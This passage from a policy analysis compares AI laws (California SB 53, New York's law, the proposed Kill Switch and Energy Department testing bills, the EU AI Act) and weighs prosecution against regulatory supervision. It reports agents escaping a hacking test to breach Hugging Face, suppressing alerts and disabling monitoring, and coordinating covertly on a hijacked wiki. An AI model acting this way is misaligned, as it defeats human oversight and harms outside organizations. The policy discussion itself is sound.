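| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
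| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Both laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers there must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers.

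California can also penalize a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, even if the company originally intended to follow it. That intent is usually a defense to federal fraud charges. A company can still limit its exposure by promising less, because the state does not set the content of the tests or approve the framework.

Neither state licenses models or can block the release of one that fails a safety test. New York's legislature passed a version of its bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was dropped in negotiations with the governor.

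The reporting duties are also narrow. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Fernhill would have to report the hospital break-in if a delayed operation injured a patient, but perhaps not if the hospital only lost two days of appointments. A separate category covers models that deceive their own developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents might have met that standard in July, but the law excludes behavior in evaluations designed to elicit it, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test is such an evaluation.

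The two laws apply to any developer that meets the thresholds and does business there, so they work to some extent as national rules. That would end if Congress overrode them or the department persuaded a court to strike them down.

### The states' investigations and California's suit

State attorneys general have so far made more use of older consumer laws. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of them served OpenAI with a subpoena. The subpoena covered advertising, methods of keeping users engaged, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily), according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). It came a month before the Hugging Face break-in, and most of its subjects concern ChatGPT's effects on its users.

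California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, focused on the break-in. He served his own subpoena on 30 September, and on 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

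The complaint also shows how much the public may not know without a reporting duty. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which the company lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but outsiders cannot judge that while the company alone decides which ones to publish.

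Bonta's first claim is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in, whereas a federal hacking charge would probably fail for lack of that proof. The maximum penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the most the two defendants could owe together would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and a related one, based on a count of its many misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

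The second claim is public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. California courts have applied it to products before. In 2017, an appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI can reply that its agents attacked one private company and that it has since repaired the fault. Bonta needs to show a continuing danger to the public. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which may help Bonta's case.

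OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the company's detailed published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. The argument may help against the unfairness and nuisance claims, because a judge will ask what a careful developer would have done. It is a weak defense against the deception claim, since a company can mislead the public about a problem its rivals share.

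Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, but the court orders he seeks could matter more. A judge who found a continuing nuisance could require stronger isolation for hacking tests, or outside checks before the tests resume, and could punish OpenAI for disobeying. The order would not bind Fernhill, which could still run the same tests without those precautions.

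## Proposed AI regulators and the European model

A regulator with authority over the whole industry could require Fernhill and OpenAI to take the same precautions, without waiting for either to break a law. Members of Congress have proposed several designs for such a regulator since 2023, but none has become law. The European Union already has such a regulator, with full powers since August 2026.

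### The licensing framework of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke the licenses. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short outline for such an agency, but not a bill.

Under the plan, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. To hold a license, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before release and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would follow strict rules on conflicts of interest.

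The senators left the size threshold, passing score, fines and route of appeal to be decided later. They wanted both the new body and injured people to be able to sue companies. They suggested a role for state attorneys general but gave the Justice Department no specific one. Licensing has since reappeared in the Senate bill that Hashim and colleagues compared with the administration's export orders.

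### Testing by the Energy Department

Blumenthal and Hawley's next proposal was a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025). It would set up a testing program in the Energy Department, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and their supercomputers. The bill covers anyone who designs, owns or substantially modifies a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Reaching that threshold takes roughly 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips a little over three months, if each runs at 40% of its top speed.

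A developer would have to take part in the program and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. It could not release a model until it had complied. Officials would test for loss of control, usefulness to foreign adversaries and "scheming behavior", meaning attempts by a model to deceive the people who run it. Officials would then give the developer a formal report.

The bill sets no passing score, so a developer that cooperated fully could release its model the day after receiving an alarming report. Officials would at least know about the danger, which they often do not under present law, but they would need some other power to act on it. A federal store of every leading developer's weights would also attract spies, though officials could reduce that risk by testing models on the developers' own computers.

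A violation would cost at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The bill does not specify who decides whether a developer has violated it, whether the fine is civil or criminal, or how a developer could appeal. It does not mention the Justice Department, but the department's lawyers would probably have to sue for the money, because federal law reserves most of the government's litigation to them. A developer could probably challenge the Energy Department's decisions under the general statute on agency action.

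The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, possibly including licenses. The program is in effect a compulsory study that could lead to a regulator.

### The shutdown bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill includes a real power to stop a model. The sponsors' copy is dated 13 July, so they had drafted it before the public knew of OpenAI's role.

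A company would have to meet three conditions before the bill applied to it:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at market prices.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar connection.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ calculations, slightly less than the Senate threshold. The two limits would diverge as chips became cheaper, because $100 million would pay for a larger model. Homeland Security would have to update its definitions every year, while the Energy Secretary could change the Senate bill's threshold only if Congress approved the change by resolution. The House bill's second condition seems to exclude a developer that only publishes its weights for others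 to download, though nobody could switch off those copies.

Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency would write the rules. Companies would have to be able to cut off individual users, stop the model from running and shut it down entirely. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Covered incidents include a model resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in economic damage.

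Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that such an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, describes the bill more broadly, as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, it would count as an incident if a model evaded monitoring, even if it had harmed nobody, but not if the model only appeared dangerous.

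The bill does not count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could exclude the Hugging Face break-in. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. But it does not define "other structured testing", which arguably includes a set of hacking exercises. The sponsors could close this gap by exempting only what happens inside the test environment.

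A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from the order to challenge it in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. Disobeying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million.

Homeland Security could refer a past, present or imminent violation to the Attorney General, who could sue in a federal district court. That route might matter more than the sponsors expect, because a developer would probably claim a right to a jury against penalties that Homeland Security imposed itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people facing SEC penalties for securities fraud have that right. The government could answer with *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which the Court let an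 agency fine employers under new workplace safety rules without a jury.

### What the elections change

Neither bill appears to have passed either chamber by early December 2026. *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter, shows no progress on the Senate bill after its referral to the Commerce Committee in September 2025. Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

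Proposals for an AI regulator will face a friendlier Congress. Democrats won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats by WilmerHale's count, with a few races apparently undecided. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Ted Cruz, who prefers light regulation, will lose the chairmanship of the Senate Commerce Committee to a Democrat.

Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least five Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. President Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take about 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. Some Republicans, such as Hawley and Moran, favor regulation, but probably not enough to override a veto. The sponsors' best chance may be to attach a narrow version, such as incident reporting, to the annual defense bill, which presidents rarely veto. Trump vetoed one in 2020, and Congress overrode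 him.

Other members of Congress want to preempt state AI laws without creating a regulator. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on most of those laws in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That September, Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed a five-year version. In Executive Order 14365, Trump asked his advisers to draft a preemption law that would exempt state laws on some subjects, including child safety. Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these proposals, and Democratic majorities are unlikely to do so without federal safety duties in exchange.

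Neither the testing bill nor the shutdown bill contains a general preemption clause, so California could keep its frontier law if either passed, as long as the state and federal laws did not conflict. The shutdown bill does override state public records laws, so companies' confidential reports would stay secret even if a state agency obtained them.

### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies to companies that sell AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the duties on general-purpose models through its AI Office. According to the Commission, these duties generally apply to a model if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ calculations. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American Senate bill's threshold.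 The Commission is reviewing the 10²⁵ figure.

Every provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, as Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) sets out. Providers must also keep technical documentation, except for some free open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test those models, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and tampering, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They do not need approval before releasing a model.

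A voluntary code of practice supplies much of the detail on how to comply with the EU AI Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code, but that Meta had not as of May 2026. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act and can expect more requests for information.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents and test models itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the office to ask for model weights and for the same access that a company's employees have. The office can also make the company turn off logging so that the company cannot watch the test.

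If the Commission finds a problem, it can tell a provider to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls these instructions "requests", but a provider that ignores one faces a fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a violation.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires only that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission could therefore punish a developer for negligently failing to control a risk, which a prosecutor using the computer fraud statute could not do.

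A company gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. If the Commission then fines it, the company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The reporting duty has already shown a weakness, which is that a company cannot report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and exchanged messages there in roughly 18,000 posts over two months. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI later filed an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not say when.

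### The planned investigations and the research exemption

In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or delay them until January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

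Even if the cases open soon, fines could take years. Under a separate law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, in December 2023 and imposed its first fine two years later.

The companies also have a serious legal defense. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting duty because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally.

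The Act may still apply to incidents that happen before a model's release. Article 55, which lists the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, covers risks that "may stem from the development" of a model, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. The code of practice also tells companies to manage risks before a release. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is strongest for a model that later goes on sale, but OpenAI has said that it never released the research model mainly responsible for the break-in.

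Pistillo (2025) argues in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the Act covers models a company uses inside its own business, unless it developed and uses them only for scientific research. That reading would help the Commission with a company like Fernhill, whose engineers use Larch to write ordinary software. It would help less with a hacking test, because Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use arguably falls outside the Act.

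The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents reached the real world by accident, so this definition fits their escape poorly.

The defense looks strong for OpenAI's unreleased model. It would be weaker for Anthropic if any of the models in its tests were already on sale in Europe. Both companies can also point out that the July break-ins happened before the Commission could impose fines, though the duties had applied since August 2025. The Commission will have a firmer basis for acting on later conduct, or on misleading answers to its October requests, which would be a separate violation.

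The American proposals would divide the work differently. Suppose that Larch and Fernhill exceed every size threshold, and that Fernhill also sells Larch in Europe:

| Design | Before Larch's release | After Larch disables the hospital system |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing framework | Fernhill needs a license and must test Larch | Fernhill reports the incident, and the licensing body can take it to court |
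| Energy Department testing | Officials test Larch but cannot fail it | Officials can ask for more information |
| Shutdown bill | Fernhill must be able to switch Larch off | Fernhill reports within 15 days, and Homeland Security can order a shutdown |
| EU AI Act | Fernhill must test Larch and reduce its risks, without needing approval | The Commission can demand changes or restrict sales in Europe |

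### Drugs and nuclear plants as models

People who want AI systems to be approved before release often point to drug regulation. Since 1962, a drug maker has had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective for a particular use, normally through clinical trials. Officials do not need to prove that the drug is dangerous to keep it off the market. The agency usually takes about a year to decide on a standard application.

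This system suits AI badly for two reasons. First, a drug trial measures a defined effect, such as lower blood pressure, in patients with a defined disease, while a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and its developer can update it every few weeks. Officials would have to choose which dangers to test for and decide how much a model must change to count as new. Second, approval before sale comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while still inside the company, as an OpenAI model did in July.

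A more useful part of drug law requires the maker of a new drug to send the FDA its plan before the first human trial and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. A similar rule for hacking tests would let officials check the sandbox before anyone switched off a model's safeguards.

Nuclear law focuses more on the operator. A company needs a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build and run a reactor, and the people at the controls need their own licenses. Inspectors can examine the plant at any time, and the commission refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department. A similar license for AI could cover training and internal use as well as sales.

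Licensing AI models would be harder than licensing nuclear reactors. Engineers know the temperature at which reactor fuel fails, so officials can write a limit into the license. Nobody can yet give a comparable number for a model's tendency to escape control. A thief could also copy a model's weights and run them abroad, whereas a reactor stays where it was built. Nuclear licensing is also slow. The application for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took about four years, and an AI developer might release several generations of models in that time.

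An AI regulator could sensibly combine advance notice of dangerous tests with on-site inspections of the largest developers. Neither measure requires officials to certify that a model is safe, which is the task they are least able to do.

### Objections to a new agency

Large companies may welcome a regulator because it burdens their smaller rivals more. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 20%. Some critics suspected this motive when Altman supported licensing in 2023. He has since changed his mind, and told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Congress can largely avoid the cost problem by exempting small companies, as the shutdown bill does.

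Even with exemptions, regulators can become too close to the few companies they supervise. The 2023 framework included conflict-of-interest rules to reduce this risk. Under its July procedure rules, the European Commission considers whether an outside expert has had a contract with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it can exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models.

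Critics also argue that rules will always lag behind the technology. The EU's experience is good evidence for this, since the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. The shutdown bill's 90-day deadline for detailed rules is ambitious, given that the Justice Department spent about ten months on its personal data rule. But the objection applies mainly to technical standards. A requirement to report incidents or keep a working off switch will not go out of date when a new model appears. Regulators can also put technical detail in guidance, which is easier to revise than a statute.

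The shortage of experts is the most practical problem. The European unit using the new powers had only 36 people in July, The Next Web reported. Christoph cites a recommendation that Europe have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In the United States, the cybersecurity agency that would run the shutdown system has had its staff and budget cut, WilmerHale notes.

The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with a panel of 60 outside specialists, described in its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. An American agency could charge developers fees to pay for skilled staff, as the FDA does with drug companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit researchers from leading AI companies.

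A regulator could also let developers do much of the testing and then review the results itself. It would need fewer staff, but still enough experts to recognize a bad test. The Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees for much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

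## Prosecution after harm compared with supervision in advance

Regulators can miss dangers, as they did with the 737 MAX, and they cost money even in years without an accident. If the threat of punishment alone made AI developers careful enough, Congress would not need to create a new agency.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument to a House committee on 15 September 2026. He said "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make those who create AI "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (Uren, 2026). Bessent complained that developers were asking for liability shields or antitrust waivers instead.

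### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when the fear of paying for an accident is enough to make a company careful, and when the government should order precautions in advance. He was writing about victims' lawsuits, not prosecutions, but the four factors he identified are useful for analyzing both.

The choice between the two depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to weigh the benefit of each precaution against its cost, so officials who know less should leave the decision to the company. This argument favors leaving the decision to AI developers, who train the models, read the logs and know what a delay would cost. Officials could easily require a test that made sense for last year's models but is useless now.

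But Shavell noted that officials can know more than companies when a risk takes special research to understand. For example, government scientists know things about biological weapons that no AI company should know. An agency can also collect warnings from the whole industry. Uren cites a Wall Street Journal report from September that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. If Google had noticed at the time and been required to report it, officials could have warned OpenAI well before its agents reached Hugging Face in July.

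Shavell's next factor is whether the company can pay. A developer with $2 billion loses the same amount in a $2 billion accident as in a $200 billion one, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger one. Insurers could demand precautions, but they have little data for pricing a catastrophe that has never happened. The threat of prison partly makes up for a company's inability to pay, but only if an executive has committed a crime. This factor favors supervision, especially for start-ups and for the worst accidents.

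A company may also never face a lawsuit, because victims often don't sue when the harm is spread thinly, appears years later or is hard to trace. Someone whose bank account is emptied by malware will rarely find out which model wrote the code. Two of the first three organizations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed. Prosecutors also have trouble proving intent, so a merely careless developer may escape criminal charges even when everyone knows what it did. These gaps are probably the best argument for supervision.

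The last factor is administrative cost. Courts and prosecutors mostly spend money on a case only after something has gone wrong, while a regulator needs staff every year and even careful companies have to file paperwork. That usually favors liability, but supervising frontier developers would be less expensive because there are few of them. If an American agency had 160 specialists, the number recommended for Europe, and each cost $300,000 a year, it would cost $48 million a year. Cutting the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by half a percentage point would cover that expense, although developers would have compliance costs too.

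Liability works well enough for everyday harms, such as a chatbot giving a customer the wrong refund, because the customer knows what happened and the company can pay. Supervision works better for rare and enormous harms. Shavell concluded that governments should often use both, with rules setting a minimum and liability pushing companies to do more where they know more than regulators.

### What a precaution is worth to a developer

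Suppose a developer can spend $50 million on a stronger sandbox and constant monitoring, and this would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm, meaning the chance multiplied by the amount, would fall from $100 million to $20 million, so the precaution would save society $80 million on average, well above its cost.

But a developer that worried only about prosecution would not take the precaution. Suppose the largest possible sanction is $2 billion and prosecutors would win a conviction after 20% of such accidents. The precaution would lower the expected sanction from $4 million (1% × 20% × $2 billion) to $0.8 million, so the developer would be spending $50 million to save $3.2 million.

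Even certain conviction would raise the saving to only $16 million. If prosecutors could instead use the formula of twice the victims' loss, the maximum fine would be $20 billion. The saving would then be $32 million at a 20% chance of conviction, which is already a high estimate for an accident that nobody intended. With that fine, the precaution would pay for itself only if the chance of conviction exceeded about 31%.

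The calculation leaves out private lawsuits and lost customers, which may matter far more. With invented but plausible figures for both, the result changes:

| What the accident would cost the developer | Average saving from the precaution |
|---|---|
| 20% chance of a $2 billion sanction | $3.2 million |
| 50% chance of paying victims the full $10 billion | $40 million |
| $3 billion in lost business | $24 million |
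| All three | $67.2 million |

A rich developer that believed these figures would buy the precaution, but prosecution would account for less than 5% of its financial reason to do so. A developer worth $2 billion could not lose more than that however many people sued, so the precaution would save it at most $16 million. It would still have no financial reason to buy it. The figures also leave out the fear of prison, which may influence executives more than any fine on the company.

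A regulator can change the result because it can punish a developer for skipping the precaution without waiting for an accident. If inspectors caught half the developers that skipped it, any fine above $100 million would make skipping it more expensive on average than complying.

The regulator could also overestimate the benefit of a precaution. If the precaution cut the risk only from 1% to 0.6%, it would prevent $40 million in expected harm but cost $50 million. Nobody can yet measure such small probabilities well for AI, so officials would sometimes order precautions that were not worth the money.

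### Blanche's objection to regulating through prosecution

On the day of Bessent's testimony, Attorney General Blanche told reporters that "there's a lot of criminal laws" and that the department would investigate anybody associated with AI who broke them. He said he did not think the department's role was to regulate AI (Reuters (2026), in *Attorney General Blanche says DOJ would probe AI-related violations*). Later that month, after AI agents had targeted government websites, he rejected calls for new AI laws on the grounds that existing ones let the department prosecute bad actors (Bacall (2026), in *AG Blanche rejects calls for new AI laws*).

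Blanche gave more of his reasoning in his December compliance memo than in his brief reported remarks. He reasons that AI falls under the same long-standing legal duties as any other product. According to Smalley, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward said the memo should also give companies "predictability".

Predictability is related to the constitutional principle of fair notice, which requires that people be able to know in advance what a criminal law forbids. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited a vague fraud statute to bribes and kickbacks partly for this reason. If prosecutors used a general statute to charge a developer over a weak sandbox, the developer would not know what standard it had to meet until it was indicted. President Trump raised a similar concern in a May 2025 order, which discourages criminal charges over regulations that people did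 not know they were breaking.

People who favor aggressive enforcement reply that law made case by case can adapt faster than written rules. Congress never fully defined insider trading, for example, so courts worked out most of the law in cases that the SEC and prosecutors brought under a general ban on fraud. Investors eventually got fairly clear rules, but some early defendants learned the limits by being sued or charged.

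Blanche is right that prosecutors should not invent safety standards, but a regulator could write them, and fair notice is a good argument for setting clear rules in advance. His point about "bad actors" also does not address the incidents that prompted the debate. Existing law probably does not cover a developer whose agent attacks a government website without being told to.

For now, Congress is not filling the gap. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The roundup also reports that Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If Florida succeeded, OpenAI would be subject to something like a license condition that did not apply to its rivals.

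### Staff and expertise

The department is far larger than any safety regulator, but it employs mostly investigators, prison staff and lawyers. These approximate figures are for 2024, before the Trump administration's staff cuts:

| Agency | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | 115,000 | $37 billion |
| Food and Drug Administration | 19,000 | $7 billion |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,800 | $940 million |
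| Federal Trade Commission | 1,300 | $426 million |

The nuclear commission had about 30 employees for each of the country's 94 working reactors, though some of those employees oversaw other uses of radioactive material. Congress allotted the government's AI testing center up to $10 million that year, about 1% of the nuclear commission's budget. Britain had given its own AI safety body £100 million in 2023.

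The department has published few figures on how many people are available for AI cases. In April 2026 Blanche announced 93 additional fraud prosecutors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Todd Blanche takes command, unveils DOJ fraud crackdown after Bondi ouster*. These prosecutors, an average of one for each US attorney's office, will also have to handle health care, tax and benefits fraud.

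Many experienced lawyers have recently left the department, according to *In AP interview, Attorney General Todd Blanche defends his record* (Durkin Richer, 2026). Elizabeth Oyer, the department's former pardon attorney, told senators in July that Blanche had fired or forced out many career employees, including her, while he was deputy attorney general (*Written Testimony of Elizabeth G. Oyer*, 2026). She has an obvious grievance, but the departures are not in dispute.

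Prosecutors can hire outside engineers for a case, and they are better than most regulators at proving that someone lied. They have more trouble judging what a careful developer would have done, because they see only the companies they investigate. A regulator that received incident reports from all developers could compare their precautions and learn from near misses.

### White House influence over charges

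Since the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, administrations of both parties have generally limited contact between the White House and prosecutors about individual cases, by custom rather than by law. Blanche, formerly Trump's personal lawyer, rejects much of this custom. In August 2026 he refused to pledge that the department would always act independently of the White House, and said "yes, of course" Trump should have a voice in individual prosecutions, according to Axios' *Blanche won't pledge DOJ independence from Trump* (2026).

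Blanche argues that, under the Constitution, the President heads the executive branch, which includes the department. He denies that Trump orders him to prosecute particular people, and said Trump "would expect me to tell him no" when they disagreed about the law. In April he had said he did not regard the President's public demands for prosecutions as pressure (Good Morning America (2026)).

Events of the past year give reason for doubt. In September 2025, Trump publicly called for the prosecution of former FBI Director James Comey, New York Attorney General Letitia James and Senator Adam Schiff. The department then charged Comey and James. A judge dismissed both cases because the prosecutor who brought them held office unlawfully, and two grand juries later declined to charge James again. Prosecutors have since charged Comey over a social media post that they say threatened Trump.

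Judges and grand juries can stop some weak cases, but they offer little protection against favoritism. Ordinarily, nobody can sue to make the department prosecute a company. A company that claims prosecutors singled it out must show that they spared similar companies and had an improper motive, which the Supreme Court made hard to prove in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996).

AI developers have particular reason to worry because several depend on the President's goodwill for contracts and export licenses. Doubts like those that followed Blanche's public defense of Nvidia weaken deterrence even if every decision is honest.

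### The antitrust lobbying claims

The most detailed allegations of political influence over a corporate case concern Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Juniper Networks, which make networking equipment. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a 15 April letter in which lawmakers asked the department's acting inspector general to investigate. The letter contains allegations rather than findings and relies largely on press reports.

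The department sued in January 2025 to stop HPE from buying Juniper for $14 billion. It said the deal would leave two companies with more than 70% of the market for wireless networks used by large organizations. HPE then reportedly hired lobbyists with White House ties, including the lawyer Mike Davis. The department settled days before the trial. HPE agreed to sell a business that served small and medium-sized customers, although the lawsuit was about harm to large ones.

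Gail Slater, who led the Antitrust Division, reportedly objected. According to the letter, Woodward, who now helps lead the department's AI task force, put the terms on her desk and told her he would fire her deputies if she did not sign. The department later fired two of them, Roger Alford and William Rinner, for "insubordination". Alford testified under oath that Davis had threatened to destroy Slater's job if she did not approve the settlement.

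The lawmakers also questioned three other mergers. In one, American Express Global Business Travel hired Ballard Partners, the former employer of then-Attorney General Pam Bondi, and paid it $200,000 in the first half of 2025. That July, the department dropped its suit to block the company's purchase of a rival. If the department had settled instead, the Tunney Act would have required a judge to review whether the terms served the public interest. A judge was still reviewing the HPE settlement when the lawmakers wrote.

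The lawmakers had good grounds to ask for an investigation of the HPE settlement, because Alford gave his account under oath and the settlement did not address the main harm alleged in the department's complaint. The settlement followed a lobbying campaign, but that does not prove the lobbying caused it. The department defended the settlement on national security grounds, arguing that it would strengthen an American competitor to China's Huawei. Alford, as a fired official, also has a reason to be critical.

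If lobbying can influence cases, it also changes the incentives of the developer in the earlier example. Once the accident has happened, the developer faces a 20% chance of a $2 billion sanction, an expected cost of $400 million. A lobbyist who could halve that chance would cut the expected cost by $200 million, while the precaution would have saved the company only $3.2 million in expected sanctions before the accident.

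### Trump v. Slaughter

A regulator could once have been more independent of the White House than the Justice Department is. The heads of many agencies served fixed terms, and the President could fire them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his priorities, and Slaughter sued.

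On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may remove FTC commissioners at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed Congress to restrict such removals. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person, who must be able to remove the officials who use it. Voters, he argued, then know whom to blame. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice.

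The ruling probably affects any AI regulator with real power. The Court treated writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing companies as executive functions. Congress likely cannot protect the members of a commission that does these things from being fired without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In a separate case on the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack.

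The Congressional Research Service explains that Congress still has other ways to limit a President's control. It could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or more than a simple majority for important decisions. Suppose an AI commission had five members, three from the President's party, and needed four votes to act. The President's allies would need at least one vote from the other side to punish a disfavored developer. But a President who wanted no regulation at all could fire the two minority members, leaving the commission unable to act.

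A new agency would probably be little more independent of the President than the Justice Department is, but it would have to follow more public procedures. To scrap a testing rule, it would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons that a court could examine. These requirements also bind agencies that are not independent. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court overturned the repeal of a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts by an agency in Reagan's Transportation Department because officials had not justified it. Prosecutors, by contrast, can drop a case against a company without giving the public any reasons.

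### How regulators and prosecutors work together

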